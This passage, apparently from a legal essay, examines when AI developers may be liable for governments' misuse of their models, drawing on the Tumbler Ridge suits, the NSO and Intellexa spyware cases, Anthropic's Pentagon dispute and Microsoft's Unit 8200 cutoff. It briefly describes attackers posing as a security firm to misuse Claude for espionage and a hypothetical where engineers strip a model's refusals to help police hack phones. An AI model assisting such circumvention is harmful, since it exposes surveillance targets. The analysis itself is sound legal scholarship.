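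Recklessness is the other possible basis for a charge. In *People v. Knoller*, a California jury convicted a woman of murder after her dogs killed a neighbour, because she had received many warnings and ignored around 30 earlier incidents. Just Security suggests that a developer might face charges if it received repeated, credible warnings of specific and imminent harm and chose not to add feasible safeguards. It also notes that a jury acquitted Ford of reckless homicide over a fuel-tank fire in a Pinto, although prosecutors argued that executives had known about the defect.

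### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

OpenAI's defence in Florida is that it couldn't have known. In the Canadian case it will struggle to say that.

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed two family members at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, then killed an educational assistant and five pupils at a school before dying by suicide. Florida's complaint gives the death toll as nine, evidently including the killer. In June 2025 OpenAI's safety team had flagged the killer's conversations about gun violence, but the company didn't tell the police.

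British Columbia sued OpenAI and Altman in federal court in San Francisco on 21 September 2026. The province's complaint asserts that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy" (quoted in Owen, *B.C. sues OpenAI*, 2026). The province wants damages for costs such as a replacement school and mental health care, and a court order changing how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence. Victims have brought separate claims, and Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI* puts their number at 37.

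The most serious allegation is that members of the safety team recommended contacting the police and that Altman and other leaders overruled them. The evidence for this is indirect. OpenAI whistleblowers spoke to the Wall Street Journal, the province cited them in its complaint, the Guardian reported on the complaint, and Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026) then summarised it. No court has tested the allegation. The chat logs and OpenAI's internal messages would be far better evidence, but British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, says the company has refused to share the killer's chat history with the province (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*).

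If the allegation is true, OpenAI's position is much worse than Twitter's was, because before the crime its employees had looked at one identified user's conversations and thought them dangerous enough to justify calling the police. Even so, silence isn't obviously assistance. A court following the Twitter ruling would probably ask what OpenAI did to help, and failing to call the police isn't help in the ordinary sense. The province's better argument is that OpenAI had a duty to act and neglected it. California has recognised such duties before. In *Tarasoff* (1976), its Supreme Court held that a therapist whose patient threatens an identifiable person must take reasonable care to protect that person. It is uncertain whether a chatbot company is enough like a therapist, and whether the police would have stopped an attack that came eight months later.

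No court appears to have ruled yet on whether OpenAI is liable for either shooting. If a court finds that OpenAI had a duty, that would also affect accomplice law, because Kagan's opinion leaves some room for liability when a supplier breaks an independent duty to act. But the judges in Twitter thought that even a duty to remove users wouldn't have turned such distant inaction into assistance.

California's own case, *People of the State of California v. OpenAI Foundation*, is the suit the state filed in November over cyberattacks, not the shootings. It concerns the company's own conduct towards the public, so a victory for the state would do little to clarify when supplying a model is assistance.

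### When looking creates liability

The two shootings show how a knowledge test discourages companies from investigating. OpenAI can say it didn't know about the Florida gunman, but it can't say that about the Tumbler Ridge shooter, whom its safety team had flagged. A company with no safety team could have said it didn't know in both cases.

Suppose D has 1,000 business customers, ten of which sell tools to police forces that torture people. A reasonable check would find eight of those ten customers. D would cut off five immediately and spend months arguing internally about the other three.

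| | D doesn't check | D checks |
|---|---|---|
| Abusive police forces still using the model | 10 | 5 |
| Customers D could be liable for if the law requires knowledge | 0 | 3 |
| Customers D could be liable for if the law asks what a reasonable check would find | 8 | 3 |

If liability depends only on what D knew, checking halves the harm but exposes D to three potential lawsuits. Basing liability on what a reasonable check would have found would encourage D to check.

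Developers can learn a great deal about how their models are misused. In November 2025 Anthropic reported a cyber espionage campaign that had used its Claude model against roughly thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. It had high confidence that a Chinese state-sponsored group was responsible. Over about ten days Anthropic investigated, banned the accounts it identified, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. The attackers had posed as a legitimate security firm, so the requests alone didn't reveal who was behind them.

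Anthropic is an unlikely accomplice on those facts, since it acted within days of finding out. But by publishing the report, it also made it harder for any developer to argue later that it couldn't foresee a government using its model this way. A company that wanted only to reduce its legal risk might have banned the accounts and said nothing. (The account is also Anthropic's own, and a company naturally prefers to publicise the misuse it stopped.)

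Hacking is probably easier to spot than repression, because attacks on computer networks look unusual while sorting and scoring a list of names looks like office work. A developer may see neither when its model runs on a customer's classified network.

The doctrine of wilful blindness partly answers the monitoring problem. American courts treat a defendant as knowing a fact if the defendant believed it was highly probable and took deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. The doctrine would cover D if its filters kept flagging V's requests and a manager switched them off for that account. Backpage's cap on child exploitation alerts is the sort of evidence a prosecutor would look for. The doctrine wouldn't cover a company that had never built the filters, or one that keeps no records because its customers want privacy. It also replaces only proof of knowledge, so an American claimant would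 still have to show culpable participation.

The other reply is to require companies to monitor for misuse. American law requires online services to report child sexual abuse material they find, but not to search for it. A full duty to monitor would remove the advantage of ignorance, but companies would have to read, or at least scan, what everyone types. On a consumer chatbot, most of the users flagged could be innocent. Suppose 500 million people use one and 500 of them are planning violence. A filter that catches 90% of the planners and wrongly flags one in 1,000 innocent users would flag 450 planners and about 500,000 innocent people.

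The objection is much weaker for business and government customers. D has perhaps a thousand of those, has contracts with them, and can ask what they sell and to whom without reading anybody's private conversations. A duty to check such customers would follow the OECD's advice on due diligence, and it would cover V. The law could also protect companies that act promptly on what they find, as American law protects banks from lawsuits over the suspicious transactions they report. Under such a rule, D could still be liable for the three customers it spent months arguing about, but not for the five it cut off.

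The duty would also have to specify whom D should tell. British Columbia's complaint is that nobody called the police, but in state A the police are committing the crime. A rule requiring developers to report suspicious users to the local authorities could even give A's police the names of dissidents who had used the chatbot to organise a protest. For misuse by a government, it makes more sense to require D to suspend the service, inform its own government, and warn the people on the list if it can do so without putting them in more danger.

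## What the spyware cases show about control after the sale

A supplier can meet a duty to cut off a dangerous customer only if it can still reach the product after selling it. That access also creates a legal risk, because a court may decide that the supplier broke the law itself rather than just helping its customer do so. Courts have examined this question most closely in cases about spyware, software that secretly takes over a phone. Spyware companies sell to governments, say that the governments alone choose whom to spy on, and keep working on the product for years afterwards.

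### WhatsApp's claim against NSO Group

NSO Group, an Israeli company, makes Pegasus, spyware that can read a phone's messages, track its location and switch on its microphone and camera. According to *Landmark summary judgment decision for Meta and WhatsApp*, by WhatsApp's lawyers at Davis Polk, NSO's customers targeted about 1,400 people through WhatsApp in April and May 2019, and the targets didn't have to click on anything for Pegasus to reach their phones.

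WhatsApp and its parent company, now called Meta, sued NSO in California that October. They alleged that NSO had violated the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, as well as California's equivalent and WhatsApp's terms of service. A fourth claim, for interfering with WhatsApp's property, failed early.

NSO has argued throughout that its government customers operate Pegasus, and it first claimed immunity from WhatsApp's lawsuit on that basis. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Spyware vendors face growing backlash, legal setbacks* explains NSO's argument that WhatsApp's real grievance was with those governments and that a company working for a state should share the state's protection from lawsuits. In 2021 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, rejected this argument, holding that an American statute determines who can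 claim this immunity and limits it to states and their organs, such as a state-run bank. The Supreme Court asked the US government for its view and then declined to hear NSO's appeal, according to the docket in CertPool's *NSO Group Technologies Limited, et al. v. WhatsApp Inc., et al*.

Likewise, vendor V couldn't claim state A's immunity in an American court by arguing that it worked for A's police. The Ninth Circuit's ruling doesn't affect the separate defence for suppliers of equipment used in combat, which the same court accepted in *Koohi*.

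### What NSO did itself

On 20 December 2024 Judge Phyllis Hamilton ruled that NSO was liable on all three remaining claims. She needed no trial because the parties mostly agreed on the facts and disagreed about their legal meaning. In the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order re Motions for Summary Judgment* (2024), she relied on things that NSO had done and not only its customers:

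- NSO took WhatsApp's software apart to see how it worked and built a modified version of the app, which its customers used to send Pegasus to a target.
- The modified app sent messages through WhatsApp's servers that made the target's phone report its operating system and memory layout. Ordinary users can't get this information, so NSO had exceeded the access that WhatsApp gives them.
- After WhatsApp closed the security hole, NSO redesigned Pegasus to avoid detection. Hamilton treated this as proof of intent.
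- NSO could hardly have obtained the software without accepting WhatsApp's terms, which forbid reverse engineering and harmful code.

NSO replied that its customers had collected the information. Hamilton relied on the Act's conspiracy clause, which also covers anyone who conspires with a hacker, so she didn't have to decide how much of each operation NSO carried out. Her ruling supports the rule that a supplier that builds the means of breaking in, and rebuilds it when it stops working, can't shift all the blame to the customer who uses it. This is narrower than a rule that control after the sale makes the supplier an actor.

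The orders contain little about what NSO's staff could see or do once a customer had started an operation, partly because NSO withheld evidence. Hamilton had ordered it to hand over Pegasus's source code, but NSO offered code from one server, which only Israeli citizens in Israel could view. As a sanction, she accepted as fact that NSO had deliberately used WhatsApp's servers in California, which Pegasus had passed through 43 times in May 2019, according to the available evidence. This finding helped give her court jurisdiction over NSO and decided part of the Californian claim, but it isn't evidence that NSO watched its customers' targets.

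NSO's statements conflict on how much it knows about its customers' use of Pegasus. In a brief supporting WhatsApp, the digital rights group Access Now (2026) and ten other organisations quote NSO as saying that it couldn't get enough data to determine whether a customer had misused Pegasus. They also quote NSO's co-founder Shalev Hulio, who said in 2019 that it would be "impossible to act" unless NSO could check. But employees told the *New Yorker* that the company gets an immediate report of every phone a customer hacks. The organisations oppose NSO and chose the quotations, but both accounts came from NSO. If the employees are right, NSO knew far more about its customers' victims than a gun maker or a phone company does.

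### The damages, the injunction and the appeal

In May 2025 a jury awarded WhatsApp the full $444,719 it had sought in compensation, plus $167,254,000 in punitive damages. On 17 October 2025 Judge Hamilton cut the punitive damages to $4,002,471, nine times the compensation. US constitutional law limits the ratio between the two, and a higher ratio requires "particularly egregious" conduct. In the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order re Motion for Permanent Injunction, Motion for Remittitur or New Trial* (2025), she wrote that courts had heard too few cases about unlawful smartphone surveillance for her to conclude that NSO's conduct met that standard, but that later courts might reach that conclusion.

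The injunction probably matters more to NSO than the money. It forbids NSO from reverse-engineering WhatsApp or opening new accounts on it, and requires it to delete the code it holds. Hamilton granted the injunction largely because NSO was still active. NSO accepted that Pegasus still collected WhatsApp messages, though it said it no longer used WhatsApp's servers to install the spyware. When WhatsApp's lawyers asked whether NSO was still working on getting around WhatsApp's security, its head of research and development answered, "this is our business." NSO told the court that an injunction could force it to close.

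Hamilton excluded NSO's government customers from the injunction because they weren't parties to the case. She also limited it to WhatsApp, leaving out Meta's other services. The injunction can still affect those customers, because they depend on NSO to find new ways into WhatsApp. A court can thus make it harder for a government that depends on its supplier to spy on people, without giving that government any orders.

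Enforcing the injunction has been difficult. In June 2026 WhatsApp asked Hamilton to hold NSO in contempt for violating it. A security engineer at Meta had found 23 new accounts with technical signatures that Meta associates with NSO's testing, but WhatsApp wouldn't explain the method in detail because spyware companies could use that information to hide better. Hamilton refused on 16 October. In her view, WhatsApp "took a calculated risk" by limiting the detail in its evidence (quoted in Smalley, 2026, *Judge denies WhatsApp’s bid to hold spyware maker in contempt*).

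Apple had dropped its own case against NSO in September 2024 for a similar reason. Lawfare's *Unpacking WhatsApp’s Legal Triumph Over NSO Group* adds that NSO had tried to publicise WhatsApp's internal investigations and its messages with Citizen Lab, the Canadian research group that investigates spyware. Natalia Krapiva, a lawyer at Access Now, told Smalley that demanding such disclosures would lead to "complete impunity for the spyware industry". That overstates the danger, since WhatsApp won the main case and might have persuaded Hamilton with a fuller account under seal. But WhatsApp's fear was reasonable, because NSO's lawyers would presumably have had to see that account.

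NSO has appealed the liability ruling, the injunction and the damages. In December 2025 Hamilton refused to suspend the injunction during the appeal, partly because NSO hadn't shown that it was likely to win, according to Mealey's *Stay Of Injunction Pending Appeal Denied In Meta Fraud Suit* (2025). *WhatsApp v. NSO Group*, by the Knight Institute, a free-speech organization that filed a brief for WhatsApp in May 2026, describes the written arguments as still under way. The Ninth Circuit had apparently not ruled by early December 2026, and it could still overturn any of these results.

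### Why a platform could win this case

WhatsApp sued NSO for harm to WhatsApp itself. It had to prove only that NSO had broken into its system and caused it some loss, whereas a torture survivor alleging complicity must prove a government's crime and the supplier's knowledge of it. It made no difference whether a target was a journalist or a terrorist, and Judge Hamilton never had to rule on a foreign government's conduct. She kept the targets' identities and occupations from the jury and, when she considered the injunction, treated them as about 1,400 people she knew nothing about.

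This made WhatsApp's case against NSO much easier to win, but the case did much less for the people NSO's customers had spied on. The compensation covers only WhatsApp's costs, and the court didn't decide whether NSO shared responsibility for what happened to those people. Victims who sue for themselves, as in *Dada v. NSO Group* and *Shehabi v. Bahrain*, first have to persuade a court to hear the case.

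In the invented example, a platform's claim could help the survivors only if V happened to have broken into that platform to collect the data for its ranking. A social network could then sue V, as WhatsApp sued NSO, and an injunction might cut off the data. If the police supplied their own arrest records instead, no platform would have a claim.

### The Predator convictions in Greece

Greek prosecutors brought criminal charges against people behind Predator, Intellexa's equivalent of Pegasus. In 2022 the financial journalist Thanasis Koukakis and Nikos Androulakis, the leader of the opposition party PASOK, revealed that their phones had been targeted with it. The head of the national intelligence service (EYP) and the general secretary of the prime minister's office left their posts that August. In July 2024 a Supreme Court prosecutor shelved the case against EYP and sent only four private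 individuals to trial, on misdemeanour charges.

On 26 February 2026 a single-judge court in Athens convicted four people of illegally accessing information systems, violating the confidentiality of communications and interfering with personal data, over 116 infected messages sent to 87 people. Amnesty International's *Greece* (2026) identifies them as Tal Dilian, a former Israeli intelligence officer who founded Intellexa, his business partner Sara Hamou, the former shareholder Felix Bitzios, and Yiannis Lavranos, whose company allegedly procured Predator. The court sentenced each defendant to 126 years and eight months, which Greek law caps at eight years for misdemeanours, and suspended the sentences until the appeal. In ICIJ's *Greek court convicts Intellexa founder Tal Dilian, three others in wiretapping scandal* (2026), the Citizen Lab researcher John Scott-Railton called the ruling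 the first conviction and prison sentence for an executive of a mercenary spyware company.

Like WhatsApp's case, this case was about the intrusions themselves, whereas the French investigation of Amesys concerns complicity in the torture that followed the surveillance. Like NSO, the defendants argued that only governments use the product. After the verdict, Dilian said that Intellexa had no "operational access after the delivery of the systems", according to The Press Project, a Greek news site. The judge's 1,930-page written decision discusses the possibility of remote access to Predator's log files, which record its activity.

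A remark Dilian made in court may have weakened that defence. While questioning Koukakis in person, he said that Intellexa didn't have unrestricted access to the logs and that they contain a phone number but not a name. PASOK's *Πρόταση Σύστασης Εξεταστικής Επιτροπής* (2026), a proposal for a new parliamentary inquiry, cites a newspaper report that took this as an accidental admission that companies like Intellexa keep records of surveillance. That is a fair reading, though a company can hold a list of numbers without knowing whose they are. PASOK has an interest in the matter because its leader was a target.

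It is still uncertain who sent the messages. MFRR, a European press freedom project, reports that the judge said the four appeared to have acted with "unknown third parties", who could have been Greek or foreign intelligence officers. According to PASOK's document, 28 of the 87 people were also under official EYP wiretaps. This overlap suggests a link to EYP, but two organisations can take an interest in the same politicians.

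The judge sent the file back to prosecutors to investigate possible espionage. On 27 April the Supreme Court prosecutor refused to reopen the case, finding no new evidence. In July a lawyer for the victims asked again for it to be reopened, citing what might be new evidence. *Predator Spyware Case Reopening Sought After Founder's Israeli Court Admission* (Carassava, 2026) reports that Dilian stated in an Israeli court filing that he sold Predator to the Greek authorities. If that is true, the Greek state probably bears substantial responsibility, and the convictions become harder to assess. The executives would look more like accomplices than hackers if government agents ran the system alone, but not if their company helped to run it.

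So far the supplier has been held to account and the state user hasn't, the reverse of what people who would hold only the state responsible recommend. None of this is final. In April, Parapolitika reported that the four defendants' appeal trial was set for 11 December 2026. Eight victims are suing Intellexa and people they link to it for €1 million each, according to The Straits Times' *Greek wiretapping victims sue spyware firm Intellexa for damages* (2026). In August, Koukakis took his complaint to the European Court of Human Rights, as Dnews' *Greek Predator Spyware Case Moves to European Human-Rights Court* (2026) reports. That court hears cases against states, so it may be the first to rule on the Greek government's part in the affair.

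### How much control an AI developer keeps

The spyware cases depended on what the supplier kept doing after the sale. What an AI developer can keep doing depends on which of the three forms of delivery it chose. The table applies to a developer that uses all the control its form of delivery gives it.

| | Hosted on the developer's servers | Installed on the customer's systems | Published weights |
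|---|---|---|---|
| What the developer can see | Requests and answers, though not always who is behind them | Little or nothing, unless the customer shares it | Nothing |
| What it can update | The model and its filters, at any time | Only what the customer agrees to install | Nothing already downloaded, though it can publish a new version |
| What it can switch off | Any account | Future updates and support, but not the installed copy | Nothing |
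| Theory of liability this best supports | Aiding and abetting if it keeps serving a customer it knows is committing crimes, negligence if it ignores warning signs, and direct liability if it takes part | Aiding and abetting through a knowing delivery or update, and negligence in choosing the customer | Negligence in the decision to release, or strict liability where a statute provides for it |

Pegasus doesn't fit neatly into any column, because NSO's customers operated it themselves, as they would an installed model, but needed NSO's engineers to keep finding ways into phones. The nearest AI equivalent would be a company that installs a hacking model for a police force and retrains it whenever a phone maker fixes the security flaw the model was using. That company would be in much the same position as NSO, even if it never saw any of the targets.

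Suppose the police of state A use developer D's hosted model to break into the phones of dissidents who have fled abroad. The attack comes from D's own computers, which makes D look more like a hacker than NSO did. But hosting the model isn't enough to make D liable under the American hacking statute, which requires intent, and at first D doesn't know what is happening. If D finds out and keeps the account open, a prosecutor could accuse it of aiding and abetting. Conspiracy would be harder to prove, because the prosecutor would have to show that D agreed to the hacking.

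The case for direct liability is even weaker for V's ranking tool. In the hacking example, D's computers carry out the forbidden act. When D's computers sort a list of names, the sorting might break a privacy law, but the torture happens later, in a police station. D's control over the model matters here mainly as evidence of what D could have known and prevented.

### The difference between Pegasus and a general-purpose model

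Developers can reasonably object that the comparison with spyware is unfair. Pegasus is designed to get past other companies' security, while most people use a hosted general-purpose model for harmless work. NSO's updates helped its customers avoid detection, whereas an AI developer's updates to its filters usually make misuse harder. Phone companies also run their services continuously and can cut customers off, and the Supreme Court compared Twitter to them when it ruled in Twitter's favor.

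This is a convincing answer to the claim that hosting a model makes the developer a direct participant, but a weaker one to a negligence claim, which depends on what precautions the company could reasonably have taken. Unlike a phone company, which doesn't listen to calls, D can filter every request and already does so for other kinds of misuse.

The objection also weakens as D tailors its service to the customer, because a series of small changes for one customer can turn a general-purpose model into a specialised tool. Suppose a police force complains that the model refuses to help it get into a suspect's phone. If D's engineers remove the refusal for that account and then rewrite the instructions each time the phone maker fixes the weakness they exploit, D is making the same sort of changes that proved NSO's intent.

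The comparison with a phone line fits AI agents less well, because an agent can take a general instruction, choose a method and carry out the steps on the developer's servers. A claimant could argue that D's system, rather than the customer, did most of the hacking. But the claimant would still have to show that someone at D intended the hacking or agreed to it. No court appears to have decided such a case against a developer over a government's hacking.

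### The incentive to give up control

If courts attach liability to control, a company can reduce its risk by giving up control. A lawyer whose only concern was keeping D out of court might advise it to publish the weights, because D then couldn't see V's requests or ignore a warning about them. The dissidents in state A would be worse off, since nobody could switch the tool off. The Future of Life Institute's bill, which is less strict on published weights than on hosted models, could strengthen that incentive.

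This is less of a worry with spyware than with AI. Phone makers and platforms keep closing the security holes that spyware uses, so a copy of Pegasus would soon lose much of its value without updates, and NSO has to keep updating it to have a product to sell. A program that ranks names doesn't depend on such holes, so V's tool could go on working for years without an update, even if D had gone out of business.

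Developers, however, earn money by charging for access, and a company that publishes its best model also gives it to competitors. Few would do that just to avoid an occasional lawsuit. A developer is more likely to keep charging customers but arrange to see less of what they do, for instance by keeping no logs or by offering an installed copy to any police force that asks for one. It could then truthfully make the statement that Dilian made about Intellexa.

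The law can remove much of this advantage by making the developer answer for how it chooses to deliver the model. In a negligence claim, a judge could ask what D knew about the customer when it handed over a copy it could never recall, and whether it could have hosted the model instead. D would often have a good reason for handing over a copy. A hospital may want its own copy to protect privacy, and a defence ministry can't send classified files to a company's servers. But if V had told D that its customers were foreign police forces, and D had responded by moving V from a hosted account to a downloadable copy, D would need a good reason for the change.

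## Whether a developer can restrict what a government does with its model

Developer D can control how a customer uses its model by keeping the model on its own servers or by writing limits into the contract. Contractual limits still apply to a copy that D can no longer monitor. But a government can demand that the supplier drop them, and can punish a refusal if the supplier depends on the government. A duty to prevent misuse makes little sense if D has no power to restrict what governments do with its model. The dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War is the best evidence so far of how much a developer can insist on.

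### Anthropic's two restrictions

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's model Claude in 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the history in its August judgment, mostly from undisputed facts. Anthropic gave these agencies looser terms than it gave the public, allowing them to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations. It still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Defense Department accepted these terms for about two years. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million.

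In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept an any-lawful-use clause. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered officials to put such a clause in all the department's AI contracts. Anthropic gave up most of its remaining limits but kept the two prohibitions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law "was not written to address".

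Spokesperson Sean Parnell replied in February that the department didn't want to conduct mass surveillance of Americans, which he said was illegal, or to use autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. The two sides therefore disagreed less about these uses than about who decides which uses are acceptable.

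Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him three days to accept. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, the department would label it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs. Anthropic refused on 26 February, after repeatedly offering to help the department move to another supplier. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

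On 3 March Hegseth made the formal designations under two statutes. The designations were based largely on a memorandum by Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated for the department. Michael wrote that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, that it wanted an "approval role" in operational decisions, and that it had become hostile in the press.

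Some of this had a factual basis. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said in December that the department would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the prohibitions. An Anthropic executive also asked a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) cites media reports that the contractor was Palantir and the operation was the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. A general could reasonably find both episodes worrying. But Amodei had told the department that Anthropic didn't object to that operation, and on 4 March Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to an agreement.

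### Two courts, two statutes

Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court, because the statutes require it.

| | California case | D.C. case |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Section 3252, a defence procurement law | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Source of the risk | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may manipulate a product |
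| Does motive matter? | Yes | No, according to the majority |
| Result | The court set the designation aside on 27 August | The court upheld the designation by 2–1 on 25 September |

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism. She also found that the government should have given Anthropic notice and a chance to respond, that Anthropic didn't fit the statute's definition of a risk, and that Hegseth had no power to stop military contractors from dealing with the company on unrelated work.

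Lin doubted that officials really feared sabotage. Before labelling Anthropic a threat, Hegseth had suggested compelling it to supply Claude, which implied that the military needed the company. Afterwards the government discussed working with Anthropic on a newer model, Mythos. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings people can't inspect. But Lin accepted that the department could choose any AI supplier.

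In Washington, D.C., Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, ruled that the 2018 Act covers even a supplier with good intentions. The definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", he wrote. Anthropic has no remote off switch, but it shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and the department needs new versions. Katsas also rejected the free speech claim. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces his reasoning that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding without reprisal, and that the department acted only when the company refused the contract term.

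Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" alongside the Act's other verbs, such as "sabotage", and concluded that it covers only deceptive and subversive acts. She thought Congress didn't mean the Act to cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse summarizes her as arguing that Anthropic did fit the definition, evidently because it left out the word "not".

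The D.C. majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower statute, so the rulings are compatible on that point. They conflict over why the government acted. Lin could point to Michael's complaints about the press, while Katsas could point to years in which Anthropic's advocacy had not hurt it. Anthropic refused the clause and publicised its refusal in the same week, so it is hard to tell which provoked the government more.

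Anthropic argued in its petition for a rehearing by the full D.C. court that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The former CIA director Leon Panetta was among those who supported a rehearing (Law360, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*). In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words show which threats it had in mind.

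The court hadn't decided whether to rehear the case by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that it probably would. Morse bases this on a small sample of three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings for the executive. For now the D.C. designation remains in force.

Neither court ordered Anthropic to accept the clause or the department to accept Anthropic's limits. The government never carried out its threat to compel supply. A developer can therefore still restrict what the US government does with its model if it is willing to lose the contract. The courts are deciding what else the government may do to a developer that sets such limits.

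### The case for the military

A commander has to know that a tool will work when soldiers need it. If the supplier sets its own restrictions on use, somebody must decide during an operation whether they apply. For example, if a ship's defence system fires automatically at approaching aircraft, the Navy might call that self-defence and the supplier might call it lethal autonomous warfare. The captain shouldn't have to ask the supplier whether the use is allowed, and an officer who fears breaching the contract may hesitate when delay is dangerous.

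A contractor that builds Claude into a planning system also passes Anthropic's terms on to everyone who uses the system. If the department allowed this, a single operation could be subject to several suppliers' rules, which might contradict each other. Replacing a model also takes time, and the department gave itself 180 days to remove Claude.

The broadest argument against letting developers restrict government use is democratic. Voters can remove a president, Congress can cut off money and courts can stop unlawful programmes, but the public has no comparable control over a company's executives. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement for a think tank close to the Trump administration, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects when the supplier of a system the military depends on reserves control over its lawful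 uses.

These are strong reasons for the department to buy from someone else, but weaker reasons to label Anthropic a security risk. Anthropic had stated its limits openly in the contract, and the department could have ended its dependence just as well by changing supplier. The department's best answer, which the D.C. majority accepted, is that contractors also use Claude in the department's systems, and checking every one of those uses would have been slow and uncertain.

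### The case for the developer

A developer knows how its model fails and can tell the military what the model can't safely do, as other manufacturers do with their equipment. A crane's maximum load is not seen as giving its manufacturer a veto over the army. Anthropic's limit on autonomous warfare was partly a safety limit of this sort. Amodei told the department that the company's proposals came from its understanding of Claude's "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes".

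The surveillance limit is harder to defend in this way. Anthropic did warn that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended, but its main complaint was that the law allows too much surveillance. That is a political opinion, and the military can fairly reply that Congress should decide. The company can respond that it is only declining to help with lawful surveillance, not preventing anyone from conducting it.

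The limits set by an any-lawful-use clause are also uncertain, because the government usually interprets the law first, sometimes in secret. From 2006 a secret American court approved the National Security Agency's bulk collection of phone records. The public learned of it in 2013, and in 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that Congress hadn't authorised it. For most of those nine years, a supplier bound by such a clause would have had no good contractual reason to object.

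Judge Henderson was concerned that if the government can label a company a threat for refusing a contract term, Anthropic's replacement must accept whatever terms the Secretary wants or risk the same label. Companies would then probably stop raising safety objections in negotiations, which would also be bad for the military. Former service secretaries and retired senior officers filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. case.

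Both the developer and the department would gain from a statute. If Congress limited domestic surveillance by AI, or set conditions for autonomous weapons, the rule would bind the department whichever model it bought, and no company would be imposing its own views. Until then, contracts will mostly determine what a developer can restrict.

### What other developers agreed to

Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that other AI developers, unlike Anthropic, accepted the department's "all lawful use" standard. In May 2026 the department announced agreements covering its classified networks with companies including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and SpaceX.

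Some agreements that accept the standard still include limits. OpenAI's agreement bars the department from using its models to direct autonomous weapons independently where the law, regulations or department policy require human control. The department can rewrite its policy, so this limit is weaker than Anthropic's. After criticism, OpenAI added a term against intentional domestic surveillance of Americans. According to press reports, Google's agreement states that its models shouldn't be used for domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but gives Google no right to veto lawful government decisions.

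OpenAI accepted looser wording than Anthropic wanted, but it hosts the model and runs its own filters, while Anthropic's stricter limits existed only in the contract. If both companies have described their arrangements accurately, OpenAI could notice a forbidden use that Anthropic would never see. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater", but he was writing about a competitor just after losing a customer, so the remark is weak evidence.

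All three companies' limits on surveillance protect people in the United States, or Americans. None would help a dissident in state A.

### Microsoft and Unit 8200

A developer or cloud company has more freedom to restrict a foreign government's use of its technology, as Microsoft showed in 2025. In August of that year the *Guardian*, working with +972 Magazine and the Hebrew site Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, Israel's main signals intelligence unit, was using Microsoft's Azure cloud to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls in Gaza and the West Bank. Sources in the unit said that officers had used the recordings to help choose bombing targets.

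Microsoft opened a review, and on 25 September 2025 its president, Brad Smith, told employees that the review had found evidence supporting parts of the report, including the Israeli defence ministry's use of AI services and of cloud storage in the Netherlands. Microsoft disabled some of the ministry's cloud storage and AI services because its terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians. It kept supplying Israel with other services, including cybersecurity.

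This is a good example of the leverage that the UN Guiding Principles tell companies to use. Microsoft didn't need a court's permission, and according to Smith it didn't read the customer's data. The investigators worked from Microsoft's own business records, such as accounts, internal documents and messages. That weakens hosts' frequent defence that respecting a customer's privacy prevents them from knowing what the customer is doing.

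But the withdrawal came late and achieved only part of what campaigners wanted. In May 2025 Microsoft announced that a review had found no evidence that the Israeli military had used its technology to harm people in Gaza, and it learned of the surveillance only through journalists with sources inside the unit. The *Guardian* also reported that the unit moved the recordings out of Microsoft's data centre within days of the first article and planned to transfer them to Amazon's cloud. A supplier can end its own contribution to the harm, but the surveillance can continue if a competitor takes the customer.

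Microsoft also ran less risk than Anthropic. Israel could cancel contracts, but it couldn't order American agencies and their contractors to drop Microsoft. A developer's own government can buy from it, regulate it, control its exports and sometimes compel it to supply its products. A company that gave in to its own government can therefore claim more believably that it had no choice than one that gave in to a foreign police force.

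### The contractor defences

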